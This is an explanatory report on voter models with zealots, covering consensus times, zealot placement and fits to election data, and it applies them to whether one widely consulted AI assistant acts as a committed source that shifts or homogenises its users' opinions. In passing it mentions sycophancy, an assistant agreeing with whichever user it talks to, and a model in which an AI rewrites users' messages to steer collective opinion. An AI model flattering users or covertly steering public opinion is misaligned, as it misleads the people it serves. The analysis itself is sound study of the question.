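# Committed sources in voter models and the effect of one widely consulted AI system on its users' opinions

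## What is a voter model, and why compare an AI system to a voter who never changes?

A voter model is a mathematical model of how opinions spread when people copy one another. Each person holds one of two opinions, "yes" or "no", and from time to time adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. They do not weigh arguments, and neither opinion is treated as correct. Mathematicians and physicists have studied the model for half a century, largely because it is one of the few models of many interacting parts that they can solve exactly.

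A common variant of the voter model adds a participant whom others copy but who never copies anyone. Physicists call such a participant a zealot. The more neutral term "committed source" also fits things that are not people, such as a party's official account, a newspaper, or possibly an AI system that millions of people consult. Whether such an AI system behaves like a committed source, and whether it makes its users' opinions more alike, depends on details that the plain model leaves out.

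### The copying rule

Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, gives the rule in three steps:

1. Pick one person at random.
2. That person adopts the current opinion of one randomly chosen contact.
3. Repeat until everyone agrees.

Take five people who are all in contact with each other. Ana and Ben start at "yes"; Chen, Dina and Emil start at "no". One possible run goes like this:

| Update | Person picked | Contact copied | Effect | Number at "yes" |
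|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2 |
| 1 | Chen | Ana ("yes") | Chen switches to "yes" | 3 |
| 2 | Ben | Emil ("no") | Ben switches to "no" | 2 |
| 3 | Dina | Emil ("no") | Dina stays at "no" | 2 |
| 4 | Emil | Chen ("yes") | Emil switches to "yes" | 3 |
| 5 | Dina | Ana ("yes") | Dina switches to "yes" | 4 |
| 6 | Ben | Emil ("yes") | Ben switches to "yes" | 5 |

After the sixth update, all five people hold "yes", so anyone picked later can only copy "yes" and no opinion changes again. With different draws, the same five people could have ended at "no".

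At the start, the number of people at "yes" rises if the draw picks one of the three "no" holders (probability 3/5) and that person copies one of the two "yes" holders among the other four (2/4), which gives 3/10. It falls if the draw picks one of the two "yes" holders (2/5) and that person copies one of the three "no" holders (3/4), which also gives 3/10. The other 4/10 of the time, nothing changes. The chances of a rise and a fall stay equal at every later count, so the group drifts toward neither side.

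That balance comes from copying a single contact. Someone with three "yes" contacts and one "no" contact adopts "yes" with probability 3/4. In a majority model the same person would always choose "yes", and larger groups would tend to win over smaller ones. Some researchers, including Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) in *Opinion Dynamics*, define the model so that everyone updates at the same time instead of one at a time.

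Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury published the rule in 1973 as a model of spatial conflict, in which species compete for territory and "copying a neighbour" means losing one's place to that neighbour. The name "voter model" came later, as Shirzadi and colleagues note. It appears in the title of the other founding paper, Holley and Liggett's *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model* (1975). Their main tool was a duality, which follows the process backwards. To find where Ben's opinion came from, one traces whom he copied, whom that person had copied before, and so on back to somebody's starting opinion.

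### Two results for a population without zealots

If each person has the same number of contacts, the chance that everyone ends up at "yes" equals the share who held "yes" at the start. For the five people above, that chance is 2/5.

Upward and downward moves are equally likely, so the expected number of "yes" holders stays at its starting value of 2. The final number is 5 with some probability E and 0 otherwise, so 5E = 2 and E = 0.4. Tracing opinions backwards gives the same answer. Once the group has reached consensus and enough time has passed, every chain of copying leads back to one original person. When all have equally many contacts, each of the five is equally likely to be that person, and two of them started with "yes", so the probability is again 2/5.

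The condition about contacts matters. Redner considers a star, a network in which one person at the centre is in contact with everybody and the others are in contact only with the centre. If the centre starts with "no" and everyone else with "yes", the chance that they all end at "no" is one half, however many people are at the edge. The central person is no more stubborn or persuasive than anyone else, but has this much influence because the others have nobody else to copy.

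The second result concerns time. Consensus always comes in a finite population (provided the network does not fall into separate pieces), but it comes more slowly the larger the population is. For a large population in which everyone is in contact with everyone, Redner derives an average of

T = −N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where N is the number of people, x is the starting share of "yes", and one unit of time is a round in which each person reconsiders once on average. From an even split this comes to about 0.69 N rounds. If people reconsider once a day, a town of 10,000 needs about 19 years and a city of a million about 1,900. The shape of the network matters too. On a line, where people copy only the person to their left or right, the time grows with the square of N, and on a flat grid it grows as N ln N, as Mobilia, Petersen and Redner recall in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter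 Model* (2007). The five people in the table are too few for Redner's formula, but direct calculation gives an average of just under 12 updates, so the run above was a quick one.

Taken literally, the plain model predicts that every population will eventually agree, but that a large one will take so long that the prediction hardly matters. Real electorates show no sign of moving toward agreement. Mobilia and colleagues point out that in American presidential elections between 1876 and 2004, excluding those with strong third candidates, the winner's share of the vote stayed between about 48 and 61 percent. The plain model also leaves out news media and all other outside influences. Several extensions address such gaps, though Redner warns that without calibration against real social data they remain "instructive theoretical games". The same warning applies to voter models of AI influence,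 which can show what would follow from an assumption but not whether the assumption is true.

### A voter who never changes

One of those extensions adds zealots, which Mobilia and colleagues define as voters that never change opinion. The only change to the rule is that a zealot keeps its opinion when drawn to update. An ordinary voter who picks a zealot as the contact still copies it as usual, and zealots in this model are no more persuasive than other voters.

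If Emil had been a zealot for "no", he would have stayed at "no" at update 4, and Ben would have copied "no" from him at update 6. The same six draws would then have left three people at "yes" instead of five. Consensus on "yes" would also have been impossible, however long the process ran. Working out how far a few zealots can move a large population requires the full mathematics.

*Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) applies a voter model with several opinions, one per party, to a dataset on the 2017 French presidential election. The official accounts of political parties serve as the zealots, each with its opinion fixed at the party it represents. The paper tests how well the model recovers the opinions of ordinary users. Party accounts suit the role of zealots because they may influence users' politics but will not change their own in response.

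### Why an AI assistant invites the comparison

An assistant here is an AI system that runs on a large language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to produce text) and that many users consult separately. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The comparison works even if an assistant believes nothing, because its "opinion" on a yes-or-no question is only how often its answers favor "yes".

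A widely consulted AI system looks like a committed source because it answers very many people and no single user obviously changes it. A user who argues with an assistant all evening does not alter what a stranger hears from it the next morning. The assistant and its users form Redner's star, except that the centre never copies. A centre that copied like everyone else already had half the influence, so one that never copies should have more.

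The idea appeared under several names in 2026. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) takes up the argument that when millions of people repeatedly consult the same tools, the output quietly shapes what they find reasonable or normal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) is a closer mathematical match. In its model, opinions are numbers between 0 ("against") and 1 ("in favour"), and an AI system rewrites the messages that users send each other. Each rewritten message is a weighted average of the sender's opinion and a fixed point that the AI treats as neutral. In a made-up example where the fixed point is 0.7 and has a weight of 20 percent, a post that expresses 0.4 reaches its readers as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. The AI's part in the model's equation is the same as that of an "invisible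 neighbor" who has a persistent opinion and influences every individual.

That is effectively a committed source, though it isn't called one. But their AI sits between people who are talking to each other. The standard voter model also assumes that people talk to each other, whereas someone who asks an assistant a question may never discuss the answer with another user.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also describes the AI as an external "stubborn agent", but the comparison to a voter who never changes fits less well here. In the paper's model, each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of that user's values and pulls the user toward it. At every step, the estimate moves some fraction of the way toward the user's current values. The assistant is therefore stubborn only in that its estimate lags behind, and it pulls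 each user toward that user's own past values, so a million assistants would pull their users in many different directions.

For an assistant to act as a committed source in the sense of the voter model, four conditions have to hold:

1. **The source is fixed.** Its answer to the question stays the same over the period in which people form their opinions. A company that replaces the underlying model, or trains it on users' reactions, loosens this condition.
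2. **It gives everyone the same answer.** Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user it is talking to, works against this, since supporters would hear "yes" and opponents "no". So does personalisation, which means adapting answers to what the assistant knows about the user.
3. **People follow it.** A voter who picks a zealot always copies the zealot. A person who reads an assistant's answer may shrug and carry on as before.
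4. **Its influence reaches the population.** Either most people put the question to the assistant themselves, or those who do pass the answer on to the rest.

All four are matters of degree, and any one can fail while the others hold. An assistant might be perfectly constant and uniform on abortion or gun control but have little effect because few people ask it about either. Or it might be very persuasive but, through sycophancy, move its users further apart.

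### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Even if all four conditions hold and the assistant does influence its users, they may not become more alike, because "the assistant changed people's opinions" can mean at least three different things.

To keep them apart, it helps to give each user a leaning, which is the long-run probability that the user holds "yes". A user with a leaning of 0.8 holds "yes" 80 percent of the time. A population then has an average leaning and a spread of leanings, usually measured by the standard deviation. Another quantity is the chance that two randomly chosen users agree at a given moment. *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), gives this chance as the sum of the squares of the shares that hold each opinion. If 60 percent of a large population hold "yes" and 40 percent hold "no", two randomly chosen users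 agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

Each row below describes a large population. In the first two rows, the population is split into two equal camps, and users make up their minds independently of each other.

| What changes | Leanings before | Leanings after | Average | Spread | Chance that two random users agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average shifts | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
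| The spread narrows | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Agreement rises | 0.5 for all, decided independently | 0.5 for all, taken from one shared daily answer | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.50 → 1 |

In the first row everyone has moved 20 points toward "yes", which may well decide a referendum. But people are no more alike by either measure, because the camps are as far apart as they were and two strangers are no more likely to agree. Homogenisation, in the sense of opinions becoming more alike, means a change like the one in the second or the third row.

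In the second row, the camps are much closer together, yet two random users agree exactly as often as before. Members of opposite camps agree more often, 48 percent of the time instead of 32, but members of the same camp agree less often, 52 percent instead of 68, because each of them has become less predictable. The two changes cancel, since the chance that two random users agree depends only on the average leaning as long as users decide independently.

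The third row drops that independence. Suppose an assistant answers "yes" on half of all days and "no" on the other half, and its users all repeat that day's answer. Each user still holds "yes" half of the time, so no individual's leaning has changed, but on any given day they all agree. A pollster who interviewed a few people every day and pooled the answers at the end of the year would report an evenly divided public.

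## How do voters who never change steer everyone else?

### One biased voter on a grid

The smallest change to a voter model is to bias one person. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, studied the effect of this change in an infinite population. He placed voters on a regular grid, where each copies only the nearest neighbours, and started them at "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The biased voter, called the zealot, favoured "yes".

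This first zealot's neighbours could flip it to "no" like anyone else. It differed from them only in that it tended to switch back to "yes" without copying anybody. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) credits Mobilia with introducing agents whose opinions never change. That doesn't quite describe this zealot, but it does describe the ones he studied with Petersen and Redner four years after his first zealot paper.

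On a line, where everyone has two neighbours, and on a flat grid, where everyone has four, the probability that a person holds "yes" climbs toward 1, however far they are from the zealot. On a three-dimensional grid, the zealot's effect settles at a level that is inversely proportional to distance. In a case that Mobilia works out, someone about three steps away ends up at "yes" with probability 0.517, compared with 0.5 without a zealot. By the same formula, the probability at thirty steps is about 0.502.

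Random walks explain the difference. When an opinion is traced back through whoever copied whom, each step leads to a randomly chosen neighbour, so the chain is a random walk on the grid. On a line or a flat grid, such a walk eventually reaches every point and keeps returning to it. It therefore visits the zealot repeatedly, and on one of those visits it finds a "yes" that the zealot adopted on its own. In three dimensions, a walk has so much room that it may wander away and never return. It has only about a one-in-three chance of ever revisiting its own starting point. A chain that never picks up the zealot's preference leads back to some voter's starting opinion, which is as likely to be "no" as "yes".

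This is also why the strength of the zealot's bias hardly matters in one or two dimensions. When a chain visits the zealot an unlimited number of times, even a slight tendency for the zealot to switch back is enough. In three dimensions the visits are few, so the bias matters more. A zealot that never changed its opinion would have about three times the effect of the one in the example.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. For someone ten steps from the zealot on a line, Mobilia's formula gives about 7,700 rounds before the probability of "yes" reaches 95 percent, if the zealot switches back as readily as other people copy. On a flat grid, where the effect grows only with the logarithm of time, it takes more than 10^20 rounds, which is too long for the zealot's eventual win to matter in practice.

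The zealot's influence fades in three dimensions only if the population is infinite. In a finite population, every walk eventually reaches the zealot, so everyone eventually adopts the zealot's opinion in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of people. Human contacts look nothing like a grid, but on other networks the zealot's influence still depends on whether chains of copying reach the zealot, and how soon.

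### Zealots in a fully connected population

Mobilia and colleagues made the population finite and the zealots' opinions completely fixed. In the simplest version, there are N voters, including Z+ zealots for "yes" and Z− zealots for "no", for a total of Z zealots. Everyone else copies as usual and can copy any other voter.

The average can then be found with very little mathematics. Copying among ordinary voters pushes it neither way, as in the plain model, so only encounters with zealots leave a net effect. Let x be the share of all voters who hold "yes", zealots included. Then, in one round:

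- Ordinary "no" holders make up a share 1 − x − Z−/N of the population, and each copies a "yes" zealot with probability Z+/N.
- Ordinary "yes" holders make up a share x − Z+/N, and each copies a "no" zealot with probability Z−/N.

Subtracting the losses from the gains (two small terms cancel) gives

average change in x per round = (Z+/N)(1 − x) − (Z−/N) x

Suppose all the zealots favour "yes", so Z− is zero. The share of "no" holders, 1 − x, then shrinks on average by a fraction Z/N each round, so it decays as e^(−Zt/N) over t rounds. A finite population is also certain to reach consensus, because there is always some chance that every remaining "no" holder will copy a zealot in the same round, leaving nobody to copy "no" from.

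In a town of 10,000 with 100 such zealots, where everyone else starts at "no", the expected number of dissenters halves about every 69 rounds. It drops below one after about 920 rounds, or two and a half years if people reconsider once a day. Without zealots, the same town would take about 19 years to agree from an even split, and might agree on either opinion. A lone zealot has much less influence. In a city of a million, halving the expected dissent takes about 690,000 rounds, or 1,900 years at one round a day, which is about as long as the city would take to reach consensus by chance alone.

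With zealots on both sides, consensus is impossible, and the average settles where gains and losses balance:

x = Z+ / (Z+ + Z−)

This average doesn't depend on the ordinary voters' starting opinions or on how many of them there are. Two zealots against one produce an average of two thirds, as do 2,000 against 1,000. The population approaches this average at the rate Z/N, the same rate at which dissent decays when all the zealots are on one side.

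Mobilia and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 voters with 180 zealots, splitting the zealots between the two sides in five different ways. The results matched their solution of the model. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the "yes" share over time that the model implies.

| Zealots for "yes" | Zealots for "no" | Average share at "yes" | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
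|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 50% | 3.4 |
| 120 | 60 | 67% | 3.2 |
| 135 | 45 | 75% | 2.9 |
| 144 | 36 | 80% | 2.7 |
| 162 | 18 | 90% | 2.0 |

In the last row, 162 "yes" zealots face 18 "no" zealots, and on average 738 of the 820 ordinary voters hold "yes". The other 82 hold "no" because of the 18 "no" zealots, who make up less than two percent of the population. Each ordinary voter keeps switching and spends about a tenth of the time at "no", so the 82 aren't always the same people.

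### Why the number of zealots matters and their share does not

When both sides have equally many zealots, Mobilia and colleagues find that the population's opinion fluctuates around its average with a width proportional to 1/√Z, where Z is the number of zealots. The size of the fluctuations therefore depends on how many zealots there are, not on their share of the population.

Two effects compete. The zealots pull the "yes" share back toward its average, and the pull closes a fraction Z/N of the gap per round. Meanwhile, the accidents of who copies whom knock the share about. Each copying event moves it by at most 1/N, and there are N events in a round, so over a round the random part has a variance of 2x(1 − x)/N. Both the pull and the knocks become weaker as the population grows, and they do so in the same proportion. The long-run variance is the variance of the knocks divided by twice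 the pull:

variance ≈ [2x(1 − x)/N] / [2Z/N] = x(1 − x)/Z

This formula does not depend on the population size N. The approximation holds when zealots are numerous but still a small part of the population. The formula is the same as the one for the sampling error of an opinion poll with Z respondents. With 100 zealots on each side, the "yes" share typically strays about 3.5 percentage points from one half, whether the population is 10,000 or ten million.

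The approximation fails when there is only one zealot on each side. The exact result in that case is that every split of the population is equally likely, so a 90 to 10 split occurs as often as an even one. With eight zealots in all, the distribution is close to a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to about 9 points with 32 zealots and about 4 with 128.

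Mobilia and colleagues estimate that the time until one side first leads by a margin m grows as e^(a m² Z), where a is a constant of order one, so leads quickly become rarer as the margin increases. They tentatively suggest that this may be why so many democracies have governments with small majorities.

Population size still affects how quickly opinion returns to its long-run average, which takes about N/Z rounds. With 200 zealots, that is about 50 rounds in the town of 10,000 but about 50,000 in the country of ten million, or 137 years at one round a day. A country could spend several generations on one side of its long-run average, and an observer who saw only those generations could not tell that opinion was away from the average.

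These results also extend to populations that aren't fully connected. Mobilia and colleagues derive the same dependence on the number of zealots for voters on a ring, and their simulations on a flat grid give results close to the fully connected case. Voters who never change also affect others when opinions lie on a continuous scale instead of being yes or no. In *Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) studied people who adjust such opinions when they meet. Their model includes stubborn agents, who represent leaders, political parties or media sources. If these agents disagree, the other people's beliefs keep fluctuating and never reach a consensus.

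### Following an opinion back to a zealot

The chain of copying that explained Mobilia's grid works on any network, including one where some people have many more contacts than others. Yildiz, Ozdaglar and colleagues proved this for voter models in 2013. A walk starts at one person and moves backwards, at each step to a contact whom the current person might have copied, until it reaches a zealot. The probability that the walk ends at a "yes" zealot equals the starting person's leaning. The result holds only if every person is connected to at least one zealot, directly or through others.

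The fully connected population is the easiest case. Each step back lands on a zealot with probability Z/N, so the walk takes about N/Z steps to reach one. The first zealot it reaches is equally likely to be any of them, so it is a "yes" zealot with probability Z+/(Z+ + Z−). This gives the same average and rate as the earlier calculation.

On a network with some structure, people's leanings differ. Put five people in a row, each in contact only with those on either side:

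Ana – Ben – Chen – Dina – Emil

Ana is a zealot for "yes" and Emil is a zealot for "no". A walk from Chen, who stands in the middle, is equally likely to reach Ana or Emil first, so his leaning is 1/2. Half the walks from Ben go straight to Ana. The other half go to Chen, and half of those end at Ana. Ben's leaning is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and by symmetry Dina's is 1/4. These leanings don't depend on the opinions Ben, Chen and Dina started with.

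Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, arrived at the same calculation using a different model. Their agents hold opinions between 0 and 1 and repeatedly move to the average of their contacts' opinions. In that model Ben's opinion would settle at 0.75, whereas in the voter model he flips between "yes" and "no" and spends three quarters of his time at "yes".

They also interpret the result as an electrical circuit. If each contact is a resistor, and Ana is held at one volt and Emil at zero, the voltage at each person in between equals that person's final opinion. The analogy makes some results easy to guess. For instance, an extra connection to a zealot moves a person's voltage toward that zealot's, but moves it less if the person has many other connections.

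Ghaderi and Srikant also allow for partially stubborn agents, who include their own initial opinion in the average at every step, with a weight K that measures how stubborn they are. As K grows without limit, the agent becomes a zealot. Mathematically, a partially stubborn agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent with one additional contact, a zealot who always holds the agent's initial opinion and whom nobody else can copy. A population of people with some attachment to their own views can thus be treated as one with many zealots.

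### Where a zealot has the most influence

If leanings depend on which zealot a backward walk reaches first, a campaign that can permanently win over only a few people should choose those whom the walks reach early. Yildiz and colleagues studied this problem for the voter model. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) gives a precise version for averaging models, in which some agents are already fixed at 0 and the task is to choose one other agent to fix at 1.

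The row of five people is enough to show that the choice matters. Leave Emil as the zealot for "no", and let a campaign turn any one of the other four into a zealot for "yes":

| Who becomes the "yes" zealot | Leanings of the other three | Average leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben 3/4, Chen 1/2, Dina 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Ben | Ana 1, Chen 2/3, Dina 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Chen | Ana 1, Ben 1, Dina 1/2 | 0.83 |
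| Dina | Ana 1, Ben 1, Chen 1 | 1.00 |

Dina is the best choice by far, even though she has no more contacts than Ben or Chen. Everyone else's path to Emil runs through her, so once she is fixed at "yes" no walk can reach him.

On a flat grid, where walks can go around an obstacle, Mobilia and colleagues placed one zealot for "yes" directly beside one for "no" among 1,000 voters. The population then spent most of its time close to consensus, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. The researchers compare the pair to a positive and a negative charge placed close together, whose fields nearly cancel at a distance. When they moved the two zealots as far apart as possible, the population no longer tended towards consensus.

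For large networks, Ghaderi and Srikant favour people with many contacts as zealots. Their upper bound on the time that opinions need to settle shrinks when the best-connected people are the zealots, because many others are then one step away. They offer this as a heuristic that still needs a rigorous justification. In the limiting case, a source is in direct contact with everybody, and the settling time in their model doesn't grow with the population. The lone zealot in the city of a million, by contrast, is only one of a million people whom anyone might copy.

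The advice to choose well-connected people can also fail. *Resisting Influence* (2018) considers a voter model in which people under outside influence spontaneously revert to their original opinion. The best targets are hubs, the people with the most contacts, if reversion is rare, but people with the fewest contacts if it is frequent. A plausible reason is that frequent reversion stops an opinion from spreading far, which removes a hub's main advantage, while someone with few other contacts is likely to copy the outside influence again soon.

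When a campaign can place several zealots, trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. The usual shortcut is to add them one at a time, each time choosing the person who moves the average opinion most. The published version of *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2022) uses this method on real Twitter networks and finds that a few well-placed zealots noticeably shift opinions, although these shifts are computed from a model.

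### Does the model fit real voters?

Gsänger, Hösel and colleagues (2024) remark in *Opinion models, data, and politics* that most papers on opinion models never compare the models with data. Mobilia and colleagues made only a limited comparison. They plotted simulated runs of 1,000 voters on the same chart as the results of American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, with the 128 years stretched over 3,000 rounds. The fluctuations look similar for a suitable number of zealots, but this is weak evidence because they were free to choose both that number and the time scale.

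*Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* reports a much stricter test, on the 2017 French election. It uses the retweets of politically active accounts during the six months before the vote. The dataset's creators had labelled each account by hand as supporting one of five parties. The zealots were 1,487 accounts of parties, local branches and activist groups. For the other 15,607 users, the only input was whom they retweeted. If a fifth of Claire's retweets came from Paul, Claire copies Paul a fifth of the time in the model. A backward walk through the retweets then gives each user a probability of supporting each party.

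The model had no parameters to tune and did not use the ordinary users' labels. The party it gave the highest probability matched the user's label in 92.5 percent of cases. The same calculation predicted whether two users supported the same party with 93 percent accuracy. For comparison, the people who labelled the accounts agreed with one another 89 percent of the time.

The model correctly identified 95 percent of the supporters of the far-right Front National but only 81 percent of Socialist supporters. The paper suggests that, after the party's five difficult years in government, Socialist voters were being pulled towards rivals on both its left and right.

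The choice of network mattered more. Accuracy fell to 84 percent when "copying" meant following an account, and to 64 percent when it meant mentioning one. In the mention network, the model identified only 2 percent of the Front National's supporters. People often mention opponents to attack them, so a rule that treats every mention as a chance to adopt the other person's opinion assigns these users the views they oppose.

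Much of this success may not need a voter model, since people retweet the party they like and one could simply count whose official accounts a user retweets. The paper compares this count with the voter model. Among the 73 percent of users who retweeted a political account directly, counting identifies 95.1 percent correctly and the voter model 96.2 percent, so including copying between users adds about one percentage point for this group. The model's main advantage is with the remaining 27 percent, who have no direct link and so can't be classified by counting.

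The test shows that a person's position in the retweet network reveals their opinion, but neither it nor the comparison with counting shows that people copy opinions from each other. The backward walk would work just as well if people first chose a party and then retweeted those who agreed with them, without copying anyone. Computer scientists use almost the same calculation, called label propagation, to fill in missing labels in many kinds of networks without assuming that anything in them copies. The French data also can't show whether opinions moved as the model describes, because the calculation covers only the steady state. The paper calls for later work that includes time.

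Researchers can also test voter models against election results, which cover far more people but give no information about individuals. Gsänger and colleagues fitted models to 42 election results from the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. They treated every electoral district as a separate run of the same random process and compared the spread of vote shares across districts with the spread that each model predicts.

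The zealots in this model "represent sources of information that stand for a specific opinion", such as politicians, friends, newspapers or social media channels, rather than people with unshakeable views. An AI assistant might be a zealot in a similar sense. Defining zealots this way also means that researchers don't count them, but choose whatever number makes the curve fit.

In a large population with a fixed number of zealots, the model predicts that the "yes" share x follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

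probability density of x ∝ x^(Z+ − 1) (1 − x)^(Z− − 1)

Population size doesn't matter here either. If district vote shares are spread around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the curve corresponds to about 12 zealots on each side, whether a district has ten thousand voters or half a million.

In comparisons by Gsänger and colleagues, models with a fixed number of zealots fitted better than models where the number grows in proportion to the population. The proportional models predict that districts with hundreds of thousands of voters will all vote nearly alike, which they don't. Making these models fit requires assuming a much smaller population than the real one, which the researchers themselves call slightly dubious.

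The models they fitted, however, were extensions of the plain zealot model. The most successful one adds a tendency for voters to discount the other side's opinions, which can produce tipping points that the plain model lacks. It also helped fit the results of the 2015 British election, in which the districts formed two separate clusters. All the models fitted the German Left Party's 2017 results poorly. Those results differed sharply between the former East and West, so treating the country as one well-mixed population made little sense.

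The objection to the Twitter test also applies to the fits to elections, and Gsänger and colleagues themselves supply the mathematics for it. They prove that many different rules for changing one's mind lead to exactly the same long-run distribution, so matching the distribution cannot identify the rule. They also note that the zealot model is identical to a standard population-genetics model of how genes spread, and that biologists used it for ants searching for food before economists used it for markets. Vote shares can also vary for reasons other than copying. Districts differ in age, income and religion, and the analysis leaves out all such differences. If those differences alone scattered the results in roughly the shape of a beta distribution, the model would fit even if no voter ever influenced another.

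Gsänger and colleagues answer that the models probably capture "at least some fundamental structure in the data", because they pass a statistical test of fit in almost all the elections. They add that only detailed political research could confirm their reading of the fitted numbers as signs of changing social interaction. The answer is fair, but the data could have such a structure whether or not voters copy each other.

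The best evidence that people copy their sources would come from a source that switched sides, such as a party account or a newspaper. The voter model predicts which people would follow it, in what order and how fast. A model in which people merely choose sources they already agree with predicts that they would leave it. Neither the French retweets nor the election results include such a switch.

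## What happens if everyone consults one source and users never talk to each other?

Most of the zealots described so far influence most people indirectly, through others who have copied them. The users of an AI assistant may not be connected to one another, but they can all put the same question to it directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper about people who make forecasts with AI help, treats such influence as a new form of social influence because it comes from "a single, authoritative, always-available source that many individuals consult privately".

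A single source that everyone consults makes its users more alike even if they never talk to each other. The size of this effect depends on how often users follow the source compared with how often they return to their own views. Seeing what conversation adds requires a model in which it can be switched off.

### A model with three influences

When a user reconsiders, one of three things happens:

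- With probability a, the user follows the assistant, whose answer is "yes" with probability p.
- With probability b, the user copies another user, chosen at random.
- With probability c, the user returns to a private view, which is "yes" with probability q.

The private view covers every influence other than peers and the assistant, such as experience, upbringing and values. The probabilities a, b and c sum to 1, and each user reconsiders once a round on average. If a and c are both zero, this is the plain voter model, and if b is zero, the users never influence each other.

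This report combines parts of published models and derives the formulas and worked figures below from them, except where a sentence credits a result to a paper.

Physicists call the private view "noise". In a "noisy" voter model, people copy each other but also occasionally change their minds at random, which is equivalent to returning to a private view with q = 1/2. The same mathematics applies to someone whose private view is nearly always "no", though "noise" describes that case poorly.

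*Voting Contagion* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2016) represents party loyalty, deep-rooted values and the mass media as fixed nodes that voters can copy, because all of them act on a voter regardless of what other voters do. But the model's predictions depend only on the total pull towards each side, so election results alone could not show whether a pull towards "yes" came from an assistant or from voters' private views.

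Real people don't have fixed values of a and c. In *Opinion Dynamics on Networks under Correlated Disordered External Perturbations*, Ramos, de Aguiar and Braha (2018) let the strength of the outside influence vary at random from one update to the next. They prove that a fully connected population then behaves exactly as if the influence had a suitably chosen constant strength. Their result covers random variation over time, but not lasting differences between people.

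### How many zealots is an assistant worth?

Suppose first that users have no private view to return to, so c = 0. If there are Z zealots in addition to N users, someone who copies a random member of the whole group copies a zealot with probability Z/(N + Z). Setting this equal to a gives

Z = aN / (1 − a)

An assistant that 1,000 users follow in 1 percent of their reconsiderations therefore counts as about 10.1 zealots. The number need not be whole. In *Noisy voter models in switching environments*, Caligiuri and Galla (2023) also allow outside "influencers" to have any total strength, because they need not be individual people. If the assistant answers "yes" only 70 percent of the time, it counts as about seven zealots for "yes" and three for "no".

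The number of zealots that an assistant is equivalent to grows with the population, so an assistant is very different from a single person who never changes their opinion. In the city of a million, a lone zealot needs about 690,000 rounds to halve the expected dissent. An assistant that people follow 1 percent of the time has the same effect as about 10,100 zealots, so it needs only 69 rounds.

Private views convert into zealots as well. Together, the assistant and the private views count as about N(a + c)/b zealots. Take 1,000 users with a = 0.05, b = 0.9 and c = 0.05, an assistant whose answer is always "yes" (p = 1), and private views that are evenly balanced (q = 0.5):

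| Influence | Zealots for "yes" | Zealots for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 56 | 0 |
| Private views | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 83 | 28 |

(Rounding makes the totals differ slightly from the sums.) The average share at "yes" is 83/111, or 75 percent, by the rule Mobilia and colleagues found for zealots on both sides.

*Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (Khalil, San Miguel and Toral, 2018) makes the same conversion in reverse. It replaces the zealots with weaker copying and extra noise that favours the side with more zealots. Two zealots with opposite opinions become noise that favours neither side.

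They also show that a little noise can keep a population away from consensus. Without zealots, their population spends most of its time near unanimity only if private views have less influence than two zealots would, one on each side. For 1,000 users, this means that users return to their private views in less than about 0.2 percent of reconsiderations. So even people who rarely think for themselves can keep a large population divided if their private views differ.

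### The average does not depend on peers

Over one round, the average share at "yes" changes by

ap + bx + cq − x = a(p − x) + c(q − x)

The second form follows because b = 1 − a − c. Peer copying has dropped out, as it does in the plain voter model. The average stops changing when the two remaining terms cancel:

x = (ap + cq) / (a + c)

This is a weighted average of the assistant's answer and the private view. Caligiuri and Galla derive a formula of this form for evenly balanced noise and note that interaction between individuals does not affect it.

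Users who never talk to each other reach the same average as users who do. Suppose they keep their current opinion whenever they would have copied a peer. The values of a and c are then unchanged, so the average and the speed at which the population approaches it are unchanged too. In the example with 1,000 users, the average moves towards 75 percent and the remaining gap halves about every seven rounds, whether or not the users talk to each other.

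Only the ratio of a to c affects the final average. If both were 0.4 instead of 0.05, the average would still be 75 percent, but the population would reach it much sooner.

If c is zero, the average ends at p for any a above zero. Suppose everyone starts at "no" and the assistant always answers "yes". If users follow it in 1 percent of reconsiderations, half of them hold "yes" after 69 rounds and 90 percent after 230. If they follow it in 0.1 percent, reaching those levels takes ten times as long, but the average ends at the same place. Even a small c can change where the average ends. If users follow the assistant 1 percent of the time and return to a private view of "no" equally often, the average stops at 50 percent.

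Fotouhi and Rabbat (2012), in *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion with a different rule. In their model, the mass media add a constant push towards one opinion whenever a person updates. The push stays the same as dissenters become fewer, so from an even split the average opinion rises at a constant rate until everyone agrees. Consensus becomes impossible only when they add stubborn people on the other side. Private views that oppose the assistant have the same effect here.

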